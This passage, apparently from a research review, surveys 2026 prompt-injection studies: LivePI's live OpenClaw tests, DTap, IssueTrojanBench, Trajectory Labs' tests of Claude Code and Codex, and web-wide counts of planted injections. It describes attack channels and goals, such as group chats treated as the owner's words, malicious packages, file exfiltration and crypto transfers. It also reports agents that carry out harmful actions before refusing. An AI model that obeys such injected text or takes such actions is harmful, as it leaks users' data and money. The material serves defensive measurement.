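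In INFUSE, attack success varied more between user tasks than between models. Averaged over models, the success rate ranged from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical writing task, while the rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The type of task explains only part of the variation between tasks, because one security task had a rate of 49.1% and another 8.5%. In five tasks with high rates, the agent had to explore its surroundings before acting, and the injected text looked plausible in those surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues chose these five because of their high rates and had no matching group of safer tasks, so they don't claim to have found the cause. The sets of attacks and models also differed somewhat between tasks.

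Which model ranks as most resistant depends on how attack success is measured. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate according to the model judge, 3.2%, but this was because a spending limit cut its runs short. Its rate was 11.4% when a program checked for traces of the attack, such as changed files, and six other models had lower rates on that measure.

Nguyen and colleagues also repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded in INFUSE's own simple harness, using the same models and tasks but running them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the others might also have failed on a second try in the original harness, but a drop this large makes it risky to apply INFUSE's rates to commercial coding agents.

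### One attack many times over

A test can contain thousands of attacks based on only a few ideas. Participants in Gray Swan's competition reused their templates, and He and colleagues found in the experiment Zorz described that automated attackers can repeat themselves on a much larger scale.

They ran two attacking programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice scenarios and kept every attack that worked. They then trained models to resist each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having the model imitate its own correct behaviour from runs without an attack. Finally, they tested each trained model with three kinds of attack that it hadn't seen. The table gives the highest success rate of the three:

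| Model and training method | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Attacks from PISmith | Worst rate after training on RL-Hammer's | Worst rate after training on PISmith's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

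The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four cases, but the evidence is limited. The final test had only 40 scenarios, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. The difference in the first row is eight scenarios, and the differences in the other rows are one or two. The two collections for Llama were also nearly the same size. The 40 scenarios are not typical, because the researchers picked ones in which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B, as Zorz notes.

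He and his colleagues think the main problem was that the attacks lacked variety. Both programs have features meant to encourage different attacks, but these features mostly respond to differences in wording. A program can satisfy them by rephrasing a trick it has already used, such as claiming that the user's task is finished.

To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then built a list of recurring strategies from the descriptions. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from an unrelated source. The grade should have kept rising as more attacks were collected if the programs had kept finding relevant new strategies. For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers haven't checked the grading model against human judgement, and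 they don't claim that low variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

Their own program, PIPETTE, gets an extra reward for successful attacks that its current list explains poorly. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other programs, and models trained on its collections had the lowest worst rate in all four cases, between 2.5% and 20.0%. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. But PIPETTE's collections were both larger and more varied, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of size and variety.

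Repetition also makes a test's results less certain than the number of attacks suggests. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

*effective number of attacks = number of attacks ÷ (1 + (copies per strategy − 1) × correlation)*

The correlation is 0 if copies of a strategy succeed or fail independently of one another, and 1 if they always have the same result. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks, ten strategies in 100 wordings each, and the correlation is 0.3. The effective number of attacks is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 33. If 200 of the attacks succeed, the success rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 points if all 1,000 attacks were independent. INFUSE's 26,220 runs likewise come from only 56 attacks and 40 tasks, so a different set of attacks could change the average by more than it would if the runs were independent.

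Repetition can distort results more when a developer trains and tests on the same collection. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attacks use one trick and the other 100 use different ones. If a model has learned to resist only the common trick, at most 10% of the attacks will succeed, even if every other attack still works. Setting aside a random fifth of the collection for testing doesn't solve this, because the common trick will appear in both the training and test sets. The developer has to set aside whole strategies or, as He and colleagues did, test with attacks from another source.

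### When a ranking is established

Suppose researchers test three agents in the same scenarios with five wordings of the same attack. The numbers are invented:

| Wording | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 2% | 14% | 6% |
| Official notice | 34% | 16% | 38% |
| Polite request | 12% | 24% | 16% |
| Step in the user's task | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Urgent warning | 7% | 28% | 11% |
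| **Average** | **15%** | **20%** | **19%** |
| **Highest minus lowest** | **32 points** | **14 points** | **32 points** |

On average, A looks five percentage points safer than B. A test that used only the official notice would have made B look 18 points safer, while one that used only the urgent warning would have made A look 21 points safer. When the range across wordings exceeds the gap between two models, one overall rate for each can't establish which is safer. The answer also depends on the attacker. One who found the best wording for each agent would succeed 34% of the time against A and 28% against B, so B would be the safer choice.

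Comparing A and C shows a limit of this rule. Their averages differ by only four points, far less than the range, yet A does better with every wording. If each rate rests on enough runs, that is decent evidence that A is safer against this kind of attack. Researchers who use the same wordings on both agents should therefore compare them wording by wording. In a real example from *Hidden in Memory*, changing the wording moved GPT-5.4's rate by 95 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate with all five wordings.

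He and colleagues' results contain both situations. They ran five fixed attacks on four models without added defences, using the same 420 AgentDojo scenarios for each attack:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 7.6% | 0.0% | 25.2% | 42.9% |
| InjecAgent's wording | 7.1% | 0.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| AgentDojo's standard note | 9.3% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 56.4% |
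| Note that uses knowledge of the tools | 12.9% | 26.9% | 41.9% | 61.2% |
| Imitation of conversation markers | 30.5% | 33.1% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| **Average** | **13.5%** | **17.7%** | **33.3%** | **47.3%** |

GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate in every row, though it nearly tied with Qwen3-4B in the last. Qwen3.6-27B and Llama were the two safest models, but it is unclear which is safer, because Qwen3.6-27B stopped the first two attacks completely and did worse than Llama against the other three. Qwen3.6-27B seems to resist openly hostile commands in particular. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, plain instructions succeeded against it 31.5% of the time, but only 4.75% of the time when they came with a command to ignore earlier instructions. Llama's low rates may be partly due to its being less capable, since it completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and Qwen3.6-27B completed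 93.8%.

The same check applies to factors other than wording. In StakeBench, attacks succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash than against GPT-5, by 26.9 percentage points when both models ran in NanoBrowser but by only 0.9 points in BrowserUse.

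## 2026: testing whole products instead of models

Most people who use AI to read their mail or fix their code use a product such as Claude Code or Codex, in which a company has added tools, permissions and safeguards to a model. The StakeBench results showed that the attack success rate against a model in one harness can be a poor guide to the rate in another. In 2026, several groups tested products directly or came close to doing so.

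### How the harness raises or lowers the risk

Suppose three products use the same model, which follows an injected instruction to forward a contract in half of all runs. The first product has no tool for sending mail, so the attack's success rate is 0%. The second has a mail tool and a safeguard that stops nine in ten such messages, so the rate is 5%. The third has the same tool and safeguard but also saves the attacker's text in its memory, and the agent reads it again in ten later sessions. The attacker then has 11 chances, and if they are independent, the probability that the contract gets out at least once is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%.

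Most parts of a harness can change the risk in either direction:

| Part of the harness | How it can lower the risk | How it can raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | An agent without a mail tool can't email a stolen file | New tools bring in more outside text and allow more kinds of harm |
| Permissions | The agent can reach only one folder or account | The agent can reach everything the user can |
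| Memory | The agent remembers the user's rules | The attacker's text survives into later sessions |
| Confirmation prompts | An attentive user refuses the harmful action | A user who approves everything by habit relies on a check that no longer works |
| Safeguards | A classifier blocks the action | Frequent false alarms lead users to switch the protection off |

Confirmation prompts protected Operator well on RedTeamCUA when the user was attentive, but real users may not be. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have taken less care because they weren't working on their own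 projects, but the decline within a session is harder to explain that way.

### What each kind of test is good for

A model-level test puts every model in the same simple harness, so researchers can attribute differences in results mainly to the models. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, for example, runs models as a generic coding agent in a sealed container, on 45 samples. GPT-4.1 fully complied with the attacker in only one of 35 samples that contained an injection. In 140 such samples across four older models, an agent remarked on the injection once. Developers need model-level tests to see whether training has worked, and to find weaknesses that a safeguard would hide until an attacker got past it.

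A product-level test is more useful to a buyer because it tests the software as sold. It can also expose mistakes in the harness that have nothing to do with the model. But a low attack success rate doesn't show which part of the product stopped the attacks, or whether that part will still be there next month.

Products are harder to test for several reasons:

- **They change often.** As Anthropic's browser tests showed, new safeguards can transform a product's rate within weeks, although the model stays the same.
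- **Testers can't see all the settings.** Some of Claude Code's screening runs on Anthropic's servers, where the company could change it without users installing anything.
- **Users change the settings too.** According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of the active command-line users have written their own rules to let commands run without asking. A test of the default settings describes only some of these people's risk.
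- **The law and the companies' terms limit what outsiders may do.** A tester can't plant attacks in public places where strangers' agents might obey them.
- **The agent's actions have real effects.** An email sent by mistake can't be called back, and a payment may be final.

Researchers who want realistic results therefore have to decide which parts to keep real.

### LivePI: OpenClaw with live accounts

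OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their chats, email and files. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed it on a rented virtual machine and gave it test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. They also gave it a working cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance and an invented user's files, which they restored before each run. The messages and payments were real, but the researchers controlled the accounts.

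The researchers gave the attacker five goals: find files related to the wallet and email them to an outsider, switch off the firewall and automatic security updates, download and run an unknown program, send an outsider a summary of the inbox, and transfer cryptocurrency. The attacks reached OpenClaw through seven channels. For three of them (email, a to-do list on the machine and an online programming tutorial), the researchers worded each goal ten ways, producing 150 cases. Each goal also appeared once in each of the three group chats, and four goals appeared as harmful code in a software package, bringing the total to 169 cases.

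GPT-5.3 judged the records of the runs, and the researchers checked evidence such as sent emails, payments and firewall settings. These are the attack success rates for OpenClaw with five different models:

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Software package | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
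| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| To-do list | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All channels | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Email, to-do list and tutorial only | 150 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 20.7% |

The last row is calculated from the others. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, but 15 of these involved group chats and two involved packages. It obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, the to-do list or the tutorial in only one of 150 cases.

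Injections sent through group chats succeeded every time because of how OpenClaw passes messages to the model. It labels the contents of emails and files as tool results, but gives group messages the same "user" label as the owner's requests. With the default settings, anyone in the group can address the agent. Even a model that ranked these labels perfectly would treat a stranger's message as the owner's. Because OpenClaw assigns the labels, testing the models alone would not have revealed the problem. Zhao and colleagues found it by reading OpenClaw's code after seeing the results, and they call it one of the main causes.

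The software package also bypasses the model's resistance to hidden instructions. Its harmful code runs when the agent installs or imports it, so the agent never has to read and obey a command. The same code would run if a human developer installed the package. The rates for this channel are very imprecise because they come from only four cases.

The overall rates depend on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. Group chats are the largest weakness but make up only 9% of the benchmark. The risk is therefore much higher than 10.7%, even with Opus, for someone who uses OpenClaw mainly in a shared work chat. Users can avoid this weakness by never adding it to a group.

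Several other choices affect the figures. The researchers ran each case only once per model. They chose the ten wordings after testing 77, which probably raised the rates. They formally define success as the agent achieving the attacker's goal, but their instructions to the judge also accept "concrete steps" toward it, so the totals may include some incomplete attacks.

Zhao and colleagues then added a defence that scans incoming text and checks each tool call against a set of rules. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls. But the researchers wrote the rules with these five goals in mind, and they counted an attack as stopped if the defence sent the action to a person for approval. If that person approved actions as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of those actions would go ahead.

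### Real harnesses in simulated services

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tests real harnesses with simulated services. It runs OpenClaw, Claude Code and two agent-building toolkits, Google's ADK and OpenAI's Agents SDK, in more than 50 imitations of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The imitations reproduce the originals' screens and the tools they offer to agents.

Simulation allows a much larger test. The researchers can reset a service to any state, run many copies at once and let the agent send money without anyone losing it. Their benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, each with a program that checks the result, compared with LivePI's 169 cases. Building it still took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months.

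It is hard to judge how much realism is lost by simulating services. If a simulated chat service delivers messages through a tool, OpenClaw would presumably label them as tool results and not as the user's words. A test set up that way would miss the fault that made every group-chat attack in LivePI succeed.

An automated attacker developed the attacks against a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed them. When the researchers ran them on the real agents, indirect attacks succeeded most often against Google's ADK, at a rate of 55.7%. Claude Code was the most resistant agent overall, but attacks against it still succeeded more than 25% of the time. The harness alone can't explain the gap, which also depends on which models ran in each harness.

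One finding does point to the harness. Agents built with ADK and the OpenAI toolkit often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. The researchers suggest this happens because these agents request several tool calls in one batch, which gives the model little chance to consider the consequences of each. A judge that read only the final answer would record a refusal, even though the agent had already carried out the action.

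Injected instructions worked more often in a tool's description or a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a certain kind of job, than in ordinary data such as emails. OpenClaw was much less susceptible to attacks in tool descriptions than the two toolkits were. Attacks succeeded more often through communication services, such as Gmail and WhatsApp, than through payment and shopping services, where agents often ignored even obvious injections.

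DTap has a separate set of attacks in which the user is the attacker. OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst on these, at 59.6%. That figure measures how often the agent helps a user do harm, so it shouldn't be averaged with the indirect injection rates or quoted as one.

### IssueTrojanBench: when the task itself is malicious

On sites such as GitHub, anyone can post an "issue", a bug report or change request, on a public project's page. Developers increasingly hand these issues to coding agents. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested how these agents handle malicious issues.

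They started with six issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests. They produced 696 malicious versions by combining four kinds of attack with six ways of delivering them, and varying details such as language and font size. They ran each version in six combinations of product (Cursor, Claude Code or Codex Desktop) and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. Of the malicious issues, 66.5% got past every protection.

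Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), an article by a software company, gives bypass rates of 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a rate of 41.1% when it ran in Cursor, so these figures don't reliably rank the products themselves. Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (2026), one of several articles about the benchmark on a site about Codex, also examines what the products contribute. In another of these articles, Vaughan reports that every failed attack failed because the model refused, and that the agent software stopped none. So although Singh and colleagues tested whole products, their results mostly describe the models inside. The products' protections may do more under stricter settings or with an attentive user.

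The large number of runs also makes the rates look more certain than they are. All 696 versions come from six issues in two projects, and other projects might give quite different results.

A malicious issue isn't always an indirect prompt injection. When a developer tells an agent to carry out an issue, the outsider's text *is* the task. These examples show the difference:

| What the user asks for | What the outsider's text asks for | Type of attack | What the agent has to notice |
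|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of an issue | Upload the project's passwords | Indirect prompt injection | The user did not ask for an upload |
| A fix for whatever the issue describes | A "fix" that removes a security check | Malicious request, passed on by an unsuspecting user | The change is harmful |
| A program that steals passwords | – | Misuse by the user | The user wants something harmful |

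Training a model to rank users above tool results helps with the first example, because the user never asked for the upload. It helps much less with the second, where obeying the user means doing what the issue says. In that case, the agent has to recognise that the change is dangerous, which may require knowing the code well. A filter that checks whether actions match the user's request has the same problem, as *AutoDojo* found with open-ended to-do lists.

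IssueTrojanBench mixes both types, since it also puts malicious text in comments, linked documents and websites that the agent reads while working on the issue. Its 66.5% rate therefore isn't directly comparable with those from AgentDojo or LivePI. The distinction makes no practical difference, though, to a developer who assigns issues to an agent without reading them.

### Claude Code and Codex: 720 attacks per model

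In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each action so that the user doesn't have to approve it, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code also scans tool results for injections and warns the model if it finds one.

To support the change, Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which describes itself in a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, as a security start-up that works with leading AI companies. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex publicly available on 17 July. It ran 72 indirect injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack succeeded if it led to an action that would have irreversibly harmed the user outside the test, such as leaking private data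 or enabling fraud.

| Product and model | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code, average of the three models | Permission checks off | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic writes that none of "the 720 attack attempts" succeeded against the three Claude models. The other figures show that this means 720 attempts per model, not 720 in total. Seventy-two scenarios with ten runs each make 720, and Codex's 19.03% is 137 out of 720. If the three Claude models had shared 720 runs, a single success would have given an average of 0.14%, so the average of 0.09% would be impossible. Two successes in 3 × 720 = 2,160 runs give a rate that rounds to 0.09%.

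The results are stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. With permission checks off, the attacks worked only twice in 2,160 runs, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 runs, assuming the runs were independent. The benefit of Codex's safeguard is much clearer, because Auto-review cut successes from 137 to 42.

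Anthropic says the results should count as measuring the underlying models. Both products used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions and in that respect only partly tested the products people use.

The comparison between the two companies also needs care. The attacker had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the test. Related models often share weaknesses, which would put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage. But Anthropic may have trained them to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. Nobody adapted the attacks to Codex or to auto mode, so a determined attacker might do better against both. Codex ran at its highest reasoning level and the Claude models at a high one. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the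 results.

Another experiment tested auto mode's classifier separately. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. If the model and the classifier failed independently, multiplying the models' 0.09% by this 7% would mean that only about one attack in 15,000 gets through the whole product. The real rate may be higher, because an attack that looks harmless enough to get past one may well get past the other, and a skilled attacker will look for such attacks.

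### What zero successes establish

No successes in 720 runs doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each run has the same chance *p* of success and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n*

If all 720 runs were independent, the bound would be 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But a model that resists an attack once will probably resist the same attack again, so ten runs of one scenario provide less evidence than ten independent runs. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the bound is about 4%.

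The truth probably lies between these extremes. Opus 4.5's results in Anthropic's browser test of February 2026 imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between attempts at the same scenario. If the same correlation applied here, the 720 runs would be worth about 720 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 195, independent ones:

| Assumption | Independent results | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 720 | 0.4% |
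| Correlation of 0.3 within each scenario | about 195 | 1.5% |
| Runs of a scenario always end the same way | 72 | 4.1% |

Running the same scenarios more times would help little. With 100 runs of each, the first bound would fall to 0.04%, but the last would stay at 4.1%. Testing three Claude models doesn't solve the problem either, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios and probably have similar weaknesses. Trajectory Labs would need over 700 different scenarios to lower the last bound to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on zero successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% by the same calculation.

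Even the 4% bound assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks users will face. One company's testers wrote them and optimised them against one older model, so no statistical formula can extend the result to different kinds of attack.

### A targeted attack on the same product

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a targeted attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August. He reported that each of the attack's three variants worked in three or four of five runs.

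Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, and four in five with anything from 28% to 99%. But five runs are enough to show that the successes weren't a fluke. If the true rate were 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million. Rehberger considers the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

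This is consistent with the result from Trajectory Labs, because an average over many attacks can be tiny even if one of them is very effective. Suppose one in every 1,000 attacks people might write works 70% of the time, and the rest never work. The average success rate is then 0.07%, and a test of 72 randomly chosen attacks has a 93% chance of including none that work. But someone who finds one of the effective attacks can expect it to succeed in most attempts. Rehberger looked for such an attack and designed it for this product, while the commissioned test used attacks from work on an older model.

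The two results may concern different types of attack. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, first treated Rehberger's finding as a failure of protection against prompt injection. Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website. A test that covers only injections can have a rate of zero while the product remains open to other attacks through outside content, with the same harm to the user.

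Anthropic says auto mode reduces the risk for most users but doesn't eliminate it. The company compares auto mode with what people do in practice, and the evidence for that comparison is strong. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in live use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and did not promise security.

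Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions one by one. But the day after Anthropic published its results, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of the zero and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. After Rehberger's report, Willison endorsed the advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys.

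A sandbox limits what a deceived agent can do but doesn't make the model harder to deceive, so a model-level test would give the same rate with or without one. LivePI checks whether an email was sent or a payment went through, which could measure the sandbox's benefit if the tester runs the agent with the same restrictions as the user.

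## 2026: how the tests compare with real attackers

Rehberger and Trajectory Labs attacked products to find out whether the attacks would work. In the spring of 2026, four groups published results from searching the public web for injections that other people had already planted. Their results are evidence about whether attack success rates overstate or understate the real danger.

### What people have planted on the web

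Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive with two to three billion pages per snapshot. It used a program to find phrases typical of injections, used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. The last two steps filtered out articles and research papers about prompt injection, which would otherwise have made up most of the matches.

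Two security companies published reports based on their own monitoring. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes 12 numbered cases and another that the team had reported in December 2025. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten that Forcepoint found by watching live websites for four common phrases.

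Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the largest count. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, and added pages from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 31,206 matches and judged about half to be real injections.

| Search | Where it looked | Injections reported | Deployed agents shown to have obeyed |
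|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl | No total given | None |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | 13 described cases | None |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's monitoring data | 10 | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl and two search engines | 15,387 on 11,722 pages | None |

These figures overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a site with hidden instructions for an agent to send US$5,000 through PayPal, and two of the searches used the same archive.

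Most of the injections were crude. Google found pranks, notes meant to improve AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

Some of Sewani's labels sound more serious than the cases they describe. Sewani classes one text as theft of an API key (a password for software), but the text also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". Players search for a flag in hacking exercises, so the page may be a puzzle. The injection that Sewani calls the most technically sophisticated is only meant to make a model refuse to answer, and a label beside it includes the words "AI funnies".

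The most elaborate case is Unit 42's thirteenth, a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it, with the text hidden in different ways. Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of all the attacks in its data aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to bypass content moderation. It doesn't say how many cases these percentages represent, but six, three and two cases out of 21 would give almost the same figures.

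Khodayari and colleagues sorted their much larger collection by purpose, sometimes giving one injection several labels:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from AI systems | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
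| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine asked only for the model's standing instructions.

In the conclusion, Sewani describes every case as ending with a real action, but none of the ten accounts shows an agent taking one. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer. The lack of confirmed successes is only weak evidence that agents resist injected text, because a search of web pages can't detect what an agent did after reading them. Evidence of that would be in the logs of the companies and people who run the agents.

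Interest in these attacks seems to be growing. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a total, that could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

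WASP and RedTeamCUA limit the attacker to what an ordinary user of a website can post, but site operators supplied 78.4% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, while visitors' comments and posts supplied only 1.4%. Evtimov and colleagues had argued that someone who controls a whole page has easier ways to do harm than hijacking an agent. That is true of a thief who runs a checkout page, but an agent may also have access to things the page can't reach. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been trying to prevent abuse of its services by sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said in December that it would stop.

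### Why a count is not a success rate

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. A count of injections planted on web pages gives neither number, because nobody knows how many agents read each page or what they did next.

The count also depends heavily on the unit. The 15,387 injections follow 363 templates, and 54 of those templates account for 95% of the injections. One template appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts (roughly, separate websites), which suggests that many hosts share a configuration. One of Sewani's ten cases closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,262 times, all on a single host, so the same site owner's idea could count as one case or more than a thousand.

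To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The researchers read all the answers.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
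| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Injections also succeeded more often when the model received the page as plain text, in 3.9% of runs compared with 0.2% to 1.1% for the other formats. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. But some of the difference comes from runs in which the model produced no summary and so couldn't follow the injection, because the two longest formats often exceeded what the smaller models could read. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

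These success rates are for text that people actually planted, but they cover only summaries. The models had no tools, so they couldn't have sent money or deleted anything. Many of the injections also asked for something harmless, and a model may be more likely to follow such a request than one to forward a contract.

The low rates fit what happened to fixed attack suites. Ninety-nine percent of the injections on the web openly try to replace the model's task, a style that newer models have become good at ignoring. InjecAgent's original wordings are therefore probably closer to today's web injections than any adaptive attacker's output is.

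### The case that tests overstate the risk

Attackers in tests often have advantages that an outside attacker would lack. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the conversation and the exact target, so they call their attack success rates an upper bound. Anthropic likewise expects real-world rates to be lower than those in its harder desktop test.

It is unclear how much knowing the user's conversation helps an attacker. CAISI's attacks on AgentDojo worked in suites they weren't written for, which suggests that an attacker can do without many details of the task. But most of INFUSE's successful attacks failed when repeated in Claude Code or Codex CLI, which suggests the opposite. The results may differ because CAISI's attacks were tried on new tasks in the same harness, while INFUSE's were tried on the same tasks in a new harness. If so, an attacker needs to know the product more than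 the user's request, and anyone can study a popular product by installing it.

Attackers need to know the exact target only for some goals. For example, they have to identify a particular email to get the agent to mark it as read, but to steal any password the agent can find, they can let it do the searching.

Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually can't see the result and revise the message, but they can buy the same product, practise on a private copy and send only the finished attack. This weakens the argument about repeated tries. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At least half of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues re-ran on Opus worked again. For an attacker who can practise, the 0.5% therefore indicates how much work it takes to find an attack, about 200 tries, and the chance that the finished attack works on its target may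 be closer to 50%.

That comparison has its own bias, because the re-runs used exactly the same conversations. A stranger's mailbox would differ from the one the attacker practiced on, so some attacks would fail. Still, one well-chosen attack can succeed more often than the average of thousands of good and bad attempts. Tests are less likely to overstate the risk to users of a widely sold product than the risk from casual attackers or the risk to private systems that outsiders can't copy.

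### The case that tests understate the risk

A real attacker can spend months on one product. Dziemian and colleagues' competition lasted three weeks and Anthropic's second bug bounty lasted one week, and participants divided their time among many models and scenarios. Extra effort clearly can matter. Anthropic found this when it obtained a stronger desktop attacker, and Rehberger's attack on Claude Code is another example.

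The web searches show little sign of such persistence. Khodayari and colleagues took the pages that contained injections in October 2025 and looked up older copies. Of the pages archived a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. Most people who plant this text seem to leave it unchanged rather than revise it as models improve.

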